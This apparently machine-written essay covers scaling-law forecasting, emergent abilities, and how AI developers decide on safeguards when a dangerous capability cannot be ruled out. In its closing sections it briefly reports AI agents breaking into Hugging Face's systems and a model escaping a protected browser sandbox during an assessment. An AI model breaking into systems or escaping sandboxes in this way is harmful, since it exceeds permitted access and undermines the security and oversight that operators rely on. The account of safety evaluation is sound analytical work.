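Most of these theories imply that the loss must flatten eventually, but they don't predict where, so the optimist's premise is only half true. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) even defines scaling laws as the rate at which performance approaches a limit. Theorists have only just managed to predict an exponent for small models, so they probably wouldn't have found the point where scaling ends by now, and their silence about it is little evidence that scaling will continue. The sceptic's argument from the lack of a guarantee fails for a similar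 reason. Networks with far more weights than examples worked for years without a guarantee, so the lack of one here is roughly what we would expect whether or not scaling continues.

The past record is better evidence than either gap. Laplace's rule of succession is a crude formula for someone who knows only how often a pattern has held. If a pattern has held s times, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(s + m + 1) that it will hold m more times. For a curve that has held through seven tenfold increases, the probability is 89% that it holds through the next one and 73% that it holds through the next three. The rule leaves out what people know about data and money, but it shows why confidence should fall as the curve is extrapolated further.

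Even if a scaling law keeps its form, it may poorly predict how much computing power a given loss will need. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other constants that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as those from the standard method. When they extended all these fits to 300 times the computing power of the largest run, the estimates of the computing power needed for a target loss differed by a factor of 14 for one set of runs and up to 146 for the others. Even with a factor of 14, a company could not tell whether it needed $1 billion or $14 billion. Better fitting narrows the range but may not eliminate it. In artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

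*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the Chinchilla formula predicted larger models' losses poorly, and did worse as the gap in computing power grew. Other forecasts have gone better. In spring 2026, the open research project Marin published a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion weights before the run finished. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the final loss was lower. Marin also claims, in the title of a report cited by FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, that the scaling laws for its Delphi models extrapolate 300 times past the fit. A prediction made in advance is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the 129-billion-weight run used only about a sixth of Chinchilla's computing power, so it is only weak evidence about the much larger runs that people argue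 over.

### The wall of late 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that leading AI companies were gaining less than they had hoped from larger training runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered the reports with "there is no wall". In December, Sutskever said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on.

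Two estimates supported the worry about data. Earlier that year, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI had estimated that the stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, a model with 10 trillion weights should be trained on 292 trillion tokens, nearly the whole stock.

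The limited supply of text was a good reason to expect slower gains from pretraining, but not a sudden halt. By the published Chinchilla constants, a very large model trained on 300 trillion tokens could reach a loss of about 1.73, close to the floor of 1.69. Developers can also reuse text, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to four passes through the same data were almost as good as new data.

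Ord raised a different problem in a 2025 essay, *The Scaling Paradox*. Kaplan's exponent for computing power was about 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. Under the Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase is enough to halve the loss above the floor. Under either formula, each further halving multiplies the computing power required and reduces the loss by a smaller amount. Scaling could therefore become too expensive even if the law held perfectly. This argument is stronger than the sceptic's point that nothing guarantees the law will hold, because it relies on the law itself.

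But pretraining is only one way of improving models. In September 2024, OpenAI began releasing models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon did the same. In early 2025, OpenAI reported scores for several of its models on the AIME, a mathematics competition. GPT-4o scored 9%, GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, scored 37%, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87%. More pretraining still helped a good deal, but learning to reason helped far more. The Chinese company DeepSeek raised one model's score on the same competition from 16% to 71% with reinforcement learning alone.

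Progress then sped up, both on METR's time horizons and in mathematics. Anyone who had expected AI as a whole to plateau soon because pretraining had plateaued mistook a limit on one method for a limit on all of them.

Pretraining may not have plateaued. Models kept improving even when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, though later stages of training probably account for some of that. Leading companies rarely publish the losses of their largest models, so outsiders can't check whether the scaling laws held for those models.

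The critics of 2024 were right that text was running short and that companies would need something besides larger pretraining runs. Progress continued, as the optimists expected, but those who relied on the loss curve were partly lucky. The Chinchilla formula has no term for reinforcement learning or for time spent reasoning, so nobody could have used it to predict where the largest gains would come from. Ord's concern about cost still applies to the new methods, because a company trains a model once but pays for long reasoning every time somebody uses it.

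### Why a law for loss is not a law for abilities

Loss is an average over every kind of text in the test data. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss then falls by only 0.0004. That drop would be too small to notice on a scaling curve, even if the skill were as important as solving equations.

Loss can follow a clean power law even when the models have no impressive abilities. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced several of the main scaling results for language with transformers that were useless for most work, since they had only two layers and could take in only 100 tokens at a time.

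*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same pretraining data, even if their designs differ. This no longer holds when the data changes, and developers often change their data to make models better at particular tasks. Lourie and other colleagues (2025) also found that as few as 39% of tasks followed a predictable curve as models grew. On other tasks, performance can jump, get steadily worse, or fall and then recover. A forecaster who picks a task at random and extends its curve may therefore be wrong more often than right.

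Small models may show no trace of an ability that larger ones will have. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) added new tasks to the training data of models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights, and controlled how often each task appeared. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. In simpler experiments, small networks learned a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it as training on common tasks overwrote the same weights. Larger networks had enough capacity to keep it. This fits the view that models learn skills roughly in order of frequency, although complexity mattered too. A small model's failure, even after very long training, is therefore weak evidence that a large one will fail.

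Forecasters can get around some of this by giving small models hints. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which small models saw part of a worked solution before they answered. With a large enough hint, even models that normally scored near zero got some answers right, and accuracy rose smoothly with both hint size and model size. The researchers fitted one curve to all these results and used it to predict the accuracy of a large model with no hints.

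Across several families of models and three benchmarks, this method cut the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, a standard curve fitted to two small models predicted a score near 100% for a larger model that scored 12%, while the forecast based on hints was off by 3 points. In another, van Adrichem and colleagues used a stronger model to guide the small models' answers and came within 3 points of a large model's score on school mathematics problems, although the large model had used a thousand times as much computing power as any in the fit. That accuracy depended on training several copies of most of the small models. With one copy of each, the average error in this series of models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs problems with known solutions, so it can't yet forecast whether a model will solve a problem that no person has solved.

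### What small experiments can predict

Small experiments are more reliable for choosing between designs than for forecasting abilities. Many researchers had concluded that scaling laws don't hold for models with fewer than about 100 million weights. Lourie and colleagues found that they hold down to 4 million, but only if experimenters very carefully tune each model's training settings, such as the learning rate. No law was visible when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but when they tried 256, the law was accurate enough to predict the loss of a model about eight times as large as any used to fit it.

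Small models need careful tuning because few combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million weights, 8% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. Trying many combinations is practical for small models, since one training run for a model with a billion weights takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million.

Lourie and colleagues tried the approach on whether a transformer should rescale its activations before or after each main step of a layer, a question that had taken the field almost three years to settle. They fitted curves to models with 4 million and 34 million weights and checked them at 134 million. Rescaling before each step was easier to tune and gave a lower loss across the sizes they tested, which agrees with what developers had learned from much larger models.

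The answer for very large models was less clear. Rescaling first stays ahead if both designs have the same loss floor, but if the experimenters fit a separate floor for each, the curves eventually cross and rescaling afterwards does better. Results from small models can't show which is right, because their losses are still far above the floor, and independent samples of small runs gave widely different estimates of the floor.

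## Whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow

A model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model grows, but its score on a particular task can stay at chance across several model sizes and then climb steeply. Some people conclude from these jumps that the next model might be able to do almost anything. Others attribute the jumps to how researchers score the tests, and conclude that nobody needs to worry about surprises.

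### Scores that stay near zero and then jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of sudden jumps in ability as models grew. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it simply by extending the smaller models' scores.

One of their curves shows scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero through several tenfold increases in training computation. The version with 13 billion weights, which took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, did much better. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but improved only at 68 billion weights and about five times as much computation.

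The Word in Context test is another example of how easily people can mistake a limit of size for a limit of method. The test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault, since GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights and also reads only from left to right, later scored above chance.

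Factors other than size also matter. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Wei and colleagues therefore don't claim that an ability appears at a fixed model size.

Wei and colleagues also warned that scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers could make gradual progress look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed near chance. But Wei and colleagues thought this could be only part of the explanation, since jumps also occurred on tasks where the model just had to choose among a few options.

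### Ten tokens that all have to be right

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps result from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers with no mistakes |
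|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |

A researcher who counted wrong tokens would see steady progress down the table, while one who accepted only perfect answers would see almost nothing in the first three rows and then a steep rise. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model in the first row has a 91% chance of scoring zero, so it seems to lack an ability that it has to a slight degree. LeCun's argument about multiplying errors uses the same arithmetic, but for one long answer instead of a series of models.

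Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea in three ways. They first gave two arithmetic tasks to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. The jump appeared when they counted only perfect answers, but disappeared when they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them. When they added many more test questions, they found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance.

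They then found that more than 92% of the jumps other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench occurred under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. On several tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped, the jump vanished under the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives to each option. The 92% figure is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench results use those two rules anyway, but that wouldn't affect the LaMDA result.

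Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. Networks that classify images usually improve gradually with size. When the researchers gave small networks credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly, the measured improvement became sudden.

These tests show that scoring can create a jump, and that it did in some well-known cases. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also admit that tokens are not independent. They assume in their calculation that p rises steadily, and don't explain why it rises or how high it will go. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

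Sometimes an all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. If a model gets only nine digits of a ten-digit account number right, the payment goes astray. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under an all-or-nothing score but gradually under a finer one. The answer depends on what somebody wants to know. A customer who needs fully correct answers will see a sudden change in how useful the model is, while a researcher studying how models learn may find no sudden change.

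### Jumps that survive a gentler score

Some jumps remain when researchers change the scoring method. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against loss instead of size.

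On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Two of these four were collections of exam questions, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The other two were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its Chinese translation. Models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion weights followed the same curves, so the threshold depended on loss and not on size.

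Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. With four options, a model that gives 25% to each scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. One that picks an option at random and gives it 100% averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly, without learning any answers. The models' Brier scores improved before the loss reached 2.2, but they beat the 0.75 of uniform guessing only after that point.

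This is good evidence against the view that scoring explains every jump. But loss depends on the training text and on how engineers split it into tokens, so a developer with different data can't use a loss of 2.2 as a warning sign. Du and colleagues also say that nothing guarantees further thresholds at larger scales.

### A smooth measure can still be hard to forecast

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that abilities are often hard to forecast even with gentler scoring, so harsh scoring is not the whole problem. The study tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests and measured how closely the result on each question followed the computing power used in training.

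The researchers began with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer among everything it could write next. On a test called ARC Challenge, this probability rose with computing power quite reliably, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. They then divided it by the total probability of all the answer options, to compare the options as a multiple-choice test does. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Using the Brier score did not strengthen the correlations, and counting correct choices weakened them further.

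To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a researcher would have to predict how much probability the model will give each wrong answer as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives 2% to the correct answer and 1% to each of three wrong ones, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. The correct answer has 40% of the probability given to the options, the largest share, so the model chooses it. A larger model gives 4% to the correct answer, 6% to one wrong answer and 1% to each of the other two. The correct answer's probability has doubled, but its share has fallen to 33%, and the larger model gets the question wrong.

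van Adrichem and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they compared models that could hardly do a task at all. They took seven weak models, ran them many times to find out how often each solved competition mathematics problems, and ranked them. They then ranked the same models by their loss on correct solutions, which is as smooth a measure as anyone could want. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two rankings agreed at only 0.33. For another seven models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the figure was −0.05. Loss on the right answer was therefore no guide there to which model was better.

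### The luck of a training run

Most of these curves contain one model at each size. But a network starts with random weights and gets its training examples in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times with different seeds. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

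At many sizes, some models did well and others failed almost completely, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models got larger. With the same data and training settings, some seeds gave a smooth curve across sizes and others gave a sudden jump. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they measured loss instead of perfect answers, so strict scoring had not created the split.

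Suppose the chance that a training run learns some skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size sees only whether each model learned the skill. The first three models will all fail 32% of the time. If the fourth then succeeds, the developer might conclude that the skill requires a model of that size, even though half of training runs at the third size would learn it.

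Some limits were real, since models with one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and success first appeared at three layers. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so a curve based on a single model at each size could badly overstate how large a model has to be.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took a finished model with half a billion weights, replaced its last layers with random ones and trained it again on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every copy scored close to zero. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all copies reached about that level or better. A model three times as large did so consistently with only 10%.

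This is indirect evidence about training a large model from scratch. Chance may also matter less for some abilities than for others. Du's three models all began to improve at about the same loss, which would be surprising if each had an independent chance of failing. Still, one failed model is weak evidence that models of its size cannot learn a skill. If half of all training runs at that size would learn it, a single run would still fail half the time, so the failure is only twice as likely if no model of that size can learn it.

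### Forecasting an ability before models have it

Theory offers little help in predicting when a new ability will appear. Shu and colleagues call the theoretical understanding of emergence "very limited" and propose a mathematical definition. Their definition depends on whether a model's performance approaches a limit as its size, data and training grow indefinitely. By this definition, emergence occurs in models built like GPT-2 but not in those built like GPT-1. The definition doesn't give the size at which a model will learn to add, because it concerns indefinite growth. Forecasters have therefore had to rely on experiments.

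One approach is to train small models specifically on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this makes the jump happen earlier, in weaker models, and that more training examples move it further. They describe a model's score as flat until its loss falls below a threshold E and rising in a straight line after that. They then fit the formula

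E = k(log D)ᵃ + C,

where D is the number of training examples and k, a and C are constants. Setting D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains gives a forecast of where the jump will come without special training.

To test this, they fitted the formula to versions of a model with 3 billion weights saved at different points in its training, nearly all of which scored at about chance. They compared the forecasts with the scores of models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. On all four tests they tried, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then checked how early they could have made a good forecast:

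| Test | Computing power at the jump, relative to the strongest model needed for a good forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These distances are short enough that a developer whose next model uses ten times as much computing power would overshoot all of them. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had forecast some abilities across a thousandfold gap, but its smaller models already had those abilities to some extent. All four jumps were also known in advance. Snell and colleagues made one forecast that went beyond the available models, for a difficult set of programming problems called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights solved only 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start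 to rise at about 325 billion weights, and probably between 250 billion and 500 billion. They could not check this without a larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same data.

The hints that van Adrichem and colleagues gave to small models reveal progress further below the scale at which ordinary scores rise. Without hints, models in the Delphi series solved no more than about 2% of the GSM8K problems until training reached 10²² operations. When the models could see a random half of the words in a worked solution, even one trained with about a thousandth of that computation solved more than 7%. To a good approximation, the score depends on a weighted sum of the model's scale and the size of the hint, so a bigger hint raises the score just as a bigger model does. The sudden rise in scores without hints then occurs where a smooth curve leaves the range in which models fail nearly every problem.

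An ordinary curve was much less accurate than the hint method, even with far better data. When it was fitted to unhinted scores from models with up to a tenth of the largest model's computing power, its forecast was 12 percentage points below that model's actual score of 25.9%. So at least some jumps that look unpredictable in ordinary scores can be predicted from other measurements.

### From the curves to fear and reassurance

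In 2023, more than 1,000 people signed an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments, partly because of a race towards "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Others hoped that models with unplanned abilities might solve some of humanity's biggest problems. *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes both reactions and offers the mirage paper as an answer to them. It concludes that we need not worry about stumbling onto AGI, and quotes Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

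Wei and colleagues called the tasks that models cannot yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". That is reasonable advice on where to look, since any new ability must come from among the things models can't do now, but it gives no reason to expect a particular one. Suppose small models fail at 95% of the hard tasks that a larger model will manage, and at all of the hard tasks that it won't. If someone starts with a 20% probability that the larger model will manage a certain task, learning that small models fail at it lowers this only to 19%. The failure is weak evidence against the larger model having the ability, and it isn't evidence for it. Wei and colleagues also say that some abilities may never emerge, and they list dozens of tasks on which even the largest models of 2022 did no better than chance.

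The reassuring conclusion is flawed in a different way, because a smooth curve gives useful warning only if someone can extend it accurately. Suppose a task needs 100 correct tokens in a row, and a forecaster expects the next model to get each one right between 97% and 99% of the time. That narrow range for per-token accuracy puts the chance of a perfect answer anywhere from 5% to 37%. Schaeffer's later work with other colleagues found that even gentle scores can follow computing power poorly. A forecaster also has to pick the right task beforehand, whereas the smooth curves in the mirage paper came from tasks that people had already singled out because of their jumps.

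An ability measured with a harsh score is still real. A model in the last row of the table above gets 35% of its answers completely right, compared with 0.1% for a model in the first row. Users, whether they mean to help or to harm, will notice that difference however gradually p rose.

An unexpected jump in scores can also have an ordinary cause, such as the format of the test. To do well on MMLU, a model has to know the subject and reply in the multiple-choice format. Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden rise in MMLU scores mainly to the format, and in their experiment the copies that scored near zero had failed to give valid answers. This could also help explain why the threshold that Du and colleagues found on exam questions remained under gentler scoring. It would not explain the threshold they found on school mathematics, where models write out their answers. Where the format is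 the cause, a jump in the score is poor evidence about when a model learned the law or chemistry in the questions.

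## Safety decisions made because a capability cannot be ruled out

Developers can't reliably predict whether a new model could help somebody build a weapon, so several leading companies test for such abilities before release. They hope to reach a rule-out judgement, which means the evidence is good enough to conclude that the model lacks the ability. In May 2025 Anthropic could not reach one for its new model, Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, although it had not concluded that the model had the ability.

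### Where Anthropic put the burden of proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets capability thresholds and lists the safeguards each one requires. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model past this threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's earlier models had only the weaker ASL-2 protections.

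Under the policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold to be unlikely to reach it, even if outsiders later improved it by widely available methods. If the company couldn't show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would also have to check that the model didn't need the still stricter ASL-4 protections.

The rule concerns only what Anthropic does, so it is not an argument from ignorance, though it resembles one. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had. Both get the same protections, but in the second case the company has not concluded that the model reached the threshold. Anthropic said that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be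 below the threshold.

Anthropic had reasons for the decision besides the tests. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had decided after its previous release to protect its next most advanced model in this way, even if it had not yet determined that the protections were necessary. It wanted to have them ready early and to learn from using them.

### What the tests found

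In its system card for Opus 4, a report published with the model, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, the company can be confident that the model lacks the ability being tested. Rule-in tests are harder, and the company concludes that a model has the ability only if it does consistently well on them. A model can do too well for the company to rule the ability out but not well enough to rule it in.

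In one test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Help available | Average score | Relative to the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
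| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but the company judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. That was reasonable given how small the groups were. The scores in the first and last rows have a margin of 13 percentage points. If this is the standard deviation among about nine people, the ratio has a standard error of roughly 0.5, so the true ratio could easily be above 2.8. However, every participant made critical mistakes.

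The other results were mixed. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic had set 50% as the threshold for ruling the capability out and 80% as the threshold for ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than its predecessor. Deloitte's specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it still made errors that would have stopped many people.

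Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 55% and about 64% on the virology tasks, both above the rule-out line. Anthropic weighed these scores against its other results and still ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It also ruled out ASL-4 for both models because neither seemed close to giving substantial help to a state weapons programme.

### Why a small probability can be enough

Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a harm of size H. If p is the probability that the harm will happen without the safeguard, the expected loss from doing nothing is p × H. The safeguard is worth its cost when this is greater than C, which means when

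p > C/H.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the harm would cost $200 billion and the safeguard costs $200 million, the harm is a thousand times as expensive, so a probability of 0.1% is enough to justify the safeguard.

The probability in this formula is the chance that the model has the ability, that somebody uses it to cause the harm, and that the safeguard could stop them. Suppose that before any tests there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that if it does, there is a 2% chance of a severe harm that the safeguard would prevent. Suppose also that a clear failure on a test is ten times as likely if the model lacks the ability, while an ambiguous result is twice as likely, and a clear success 20 times as likely, if the model has it. The table shows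 how each result would change the initial figures.

| Test result | Chance that the model has the ability | Chance of preventable harm | Worth acting if H is 1,000 times C? | If H is 100 times C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% | 0.2% | Yes | No |
| Clear failure | 1.1% | 0.02% | No | No |
| Ambiguous | 18% | 0.36% | Yes | No |
| Clear success | 69% | 1.4% | Yes | Yes |

If an ambiguous result leaves an 82% chance that a model lacks an ability, a forecaster should say that the model probably lacks it. A developer with the same evidence should still pay for the cheaper safeguard. Both are right, because the forecaster only has to say what is likely, while the developer also has to consider how bad each kind of error would be. The same reasoning applies to treating a gun as loaded when nobody has checked it.

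With these numbers, the less burdensome safeguard is worthwhile before any test and remains so unless the model clearly fails one. Anthropic's rule of acting unless it can rule the ability out therefore makes sense when the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm. The rule makes less sense for a more burdensome measure, such as withholding a model altogether, which the last column shows is worthwhile only with strong evidence that the ability is present.

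The ASL-3 safeguards seem to have been a fairly small burden. Anthropic added programs called classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. It also tightened security against theft of the model's weights, such as by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The company expected the classifiers to need moderate extra computation and to block some legitimate requests. Anthropic (2026) later described the burden of ASL-3 on its operations as reasonable.

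A safeguard also prevents less harm if criminals can get the same help from another company's unprotected model. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards in that situation only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's.

### How OpenAI and Google word such decisions

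OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, the lower of its two main capability thresholds. In July 2025, it said it would treat its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI researcher said that nobody could be sure of the danger, but that releasing the system without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

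This is close to Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4, but OpenAI's written rule is less strict. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, may conclude that a model has not reached a threshold if the model's scores on automated tests stay below set levels. The group uses "holistic judgment" and can ask for more research when it is unsure. The 2025 framework does not require the group to treat a model as having reached a threshold just because it cannot rule that out, though the company must start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross one.

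Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) nearly reverses the burden of proof. Google deems a model's risk acceptable if its assessment does not indicate that the model has reached one of the listed capability levels. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels, to allow time to respond before a model becomes dangerous. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

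An early alert threshold can serve much the same purpose as Anthropic's rule if Google sets it low enough and leaves it there. But when a model reaches the threshold and Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may respond in part by changing the threshold. Google says the reason is to preserve a suitable safety margin. Outsiders would need to see the evidence to know whether a particular change preserved the margin or reduced it.

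### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI made both kinds of judgement about hacking in the summer of 2026. Its Critical level for cybersecurity means a model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In July, OpenAI concluded that its GPT-5.6 models did not reach this level because they had failed to carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets on their own. It still treated them as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

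The next model, Astra, did much better. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

These measures were a greater burden than Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The pause was partly due to doubts about Astra and partly because other OpenAI agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging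 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later with additional safeguards, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

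If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker security. The delay in reaching a conclusion also helped the company. Its 2025 framework calls for it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so it never publicly had a model that it knew to be Critical and had not yet made safe.

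### Whether anything can be ruled out

One objection is that nobody can prove a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt or tool might bring it out. OpenAI partly accepts this, and treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. If companies had to be certain that a model lacked an ability before leaving out a safeguard, they would have to apply every safeguard to every model.

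Safety decisions don't require certainty that a model lacks a capability, as the judgements about Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.6 show. Under the cost rule, a company only has to bring the probability of harm below C/H, which is more than zero. In the table above, a clear failure is enough, even though it leaves a 1.1% chance that the model has the capability.

But this rule is easy to abuse, because anyone who assumes a large enough harm can justify almost any safeguard. If H were a million times C, even a clear failure in the example would not justify skipping the cheap safeguard. Companies can limit this abuse by stating their thresholds and harm estimates before they see the results. Anthropic's ratios of 2.8 and 5 are thresholds of this kind, but the system card doesn't explain in any detail how the company chose them.

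Anthropic also departed from its stated thresholds, being stricter with Opus 4 in the human trial and more lenient with Sonnet 4 on the virology tasks. Google also acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Companies can't avoid judgement when their tests only roughly resemble the real danger, but a threshold that a company can overrule protects less against wishful thinking than one it has to follow.

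### Tests that every new model passes

A more serious problem is that models now do well on most of the easier tests. Even on a virology test where experts average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher, yet Anthropic had ruled out ASL-3 for it. Once models on both sides of a threshold pass a test, the company can learn almost nothing from a pass about which side a new model is on.

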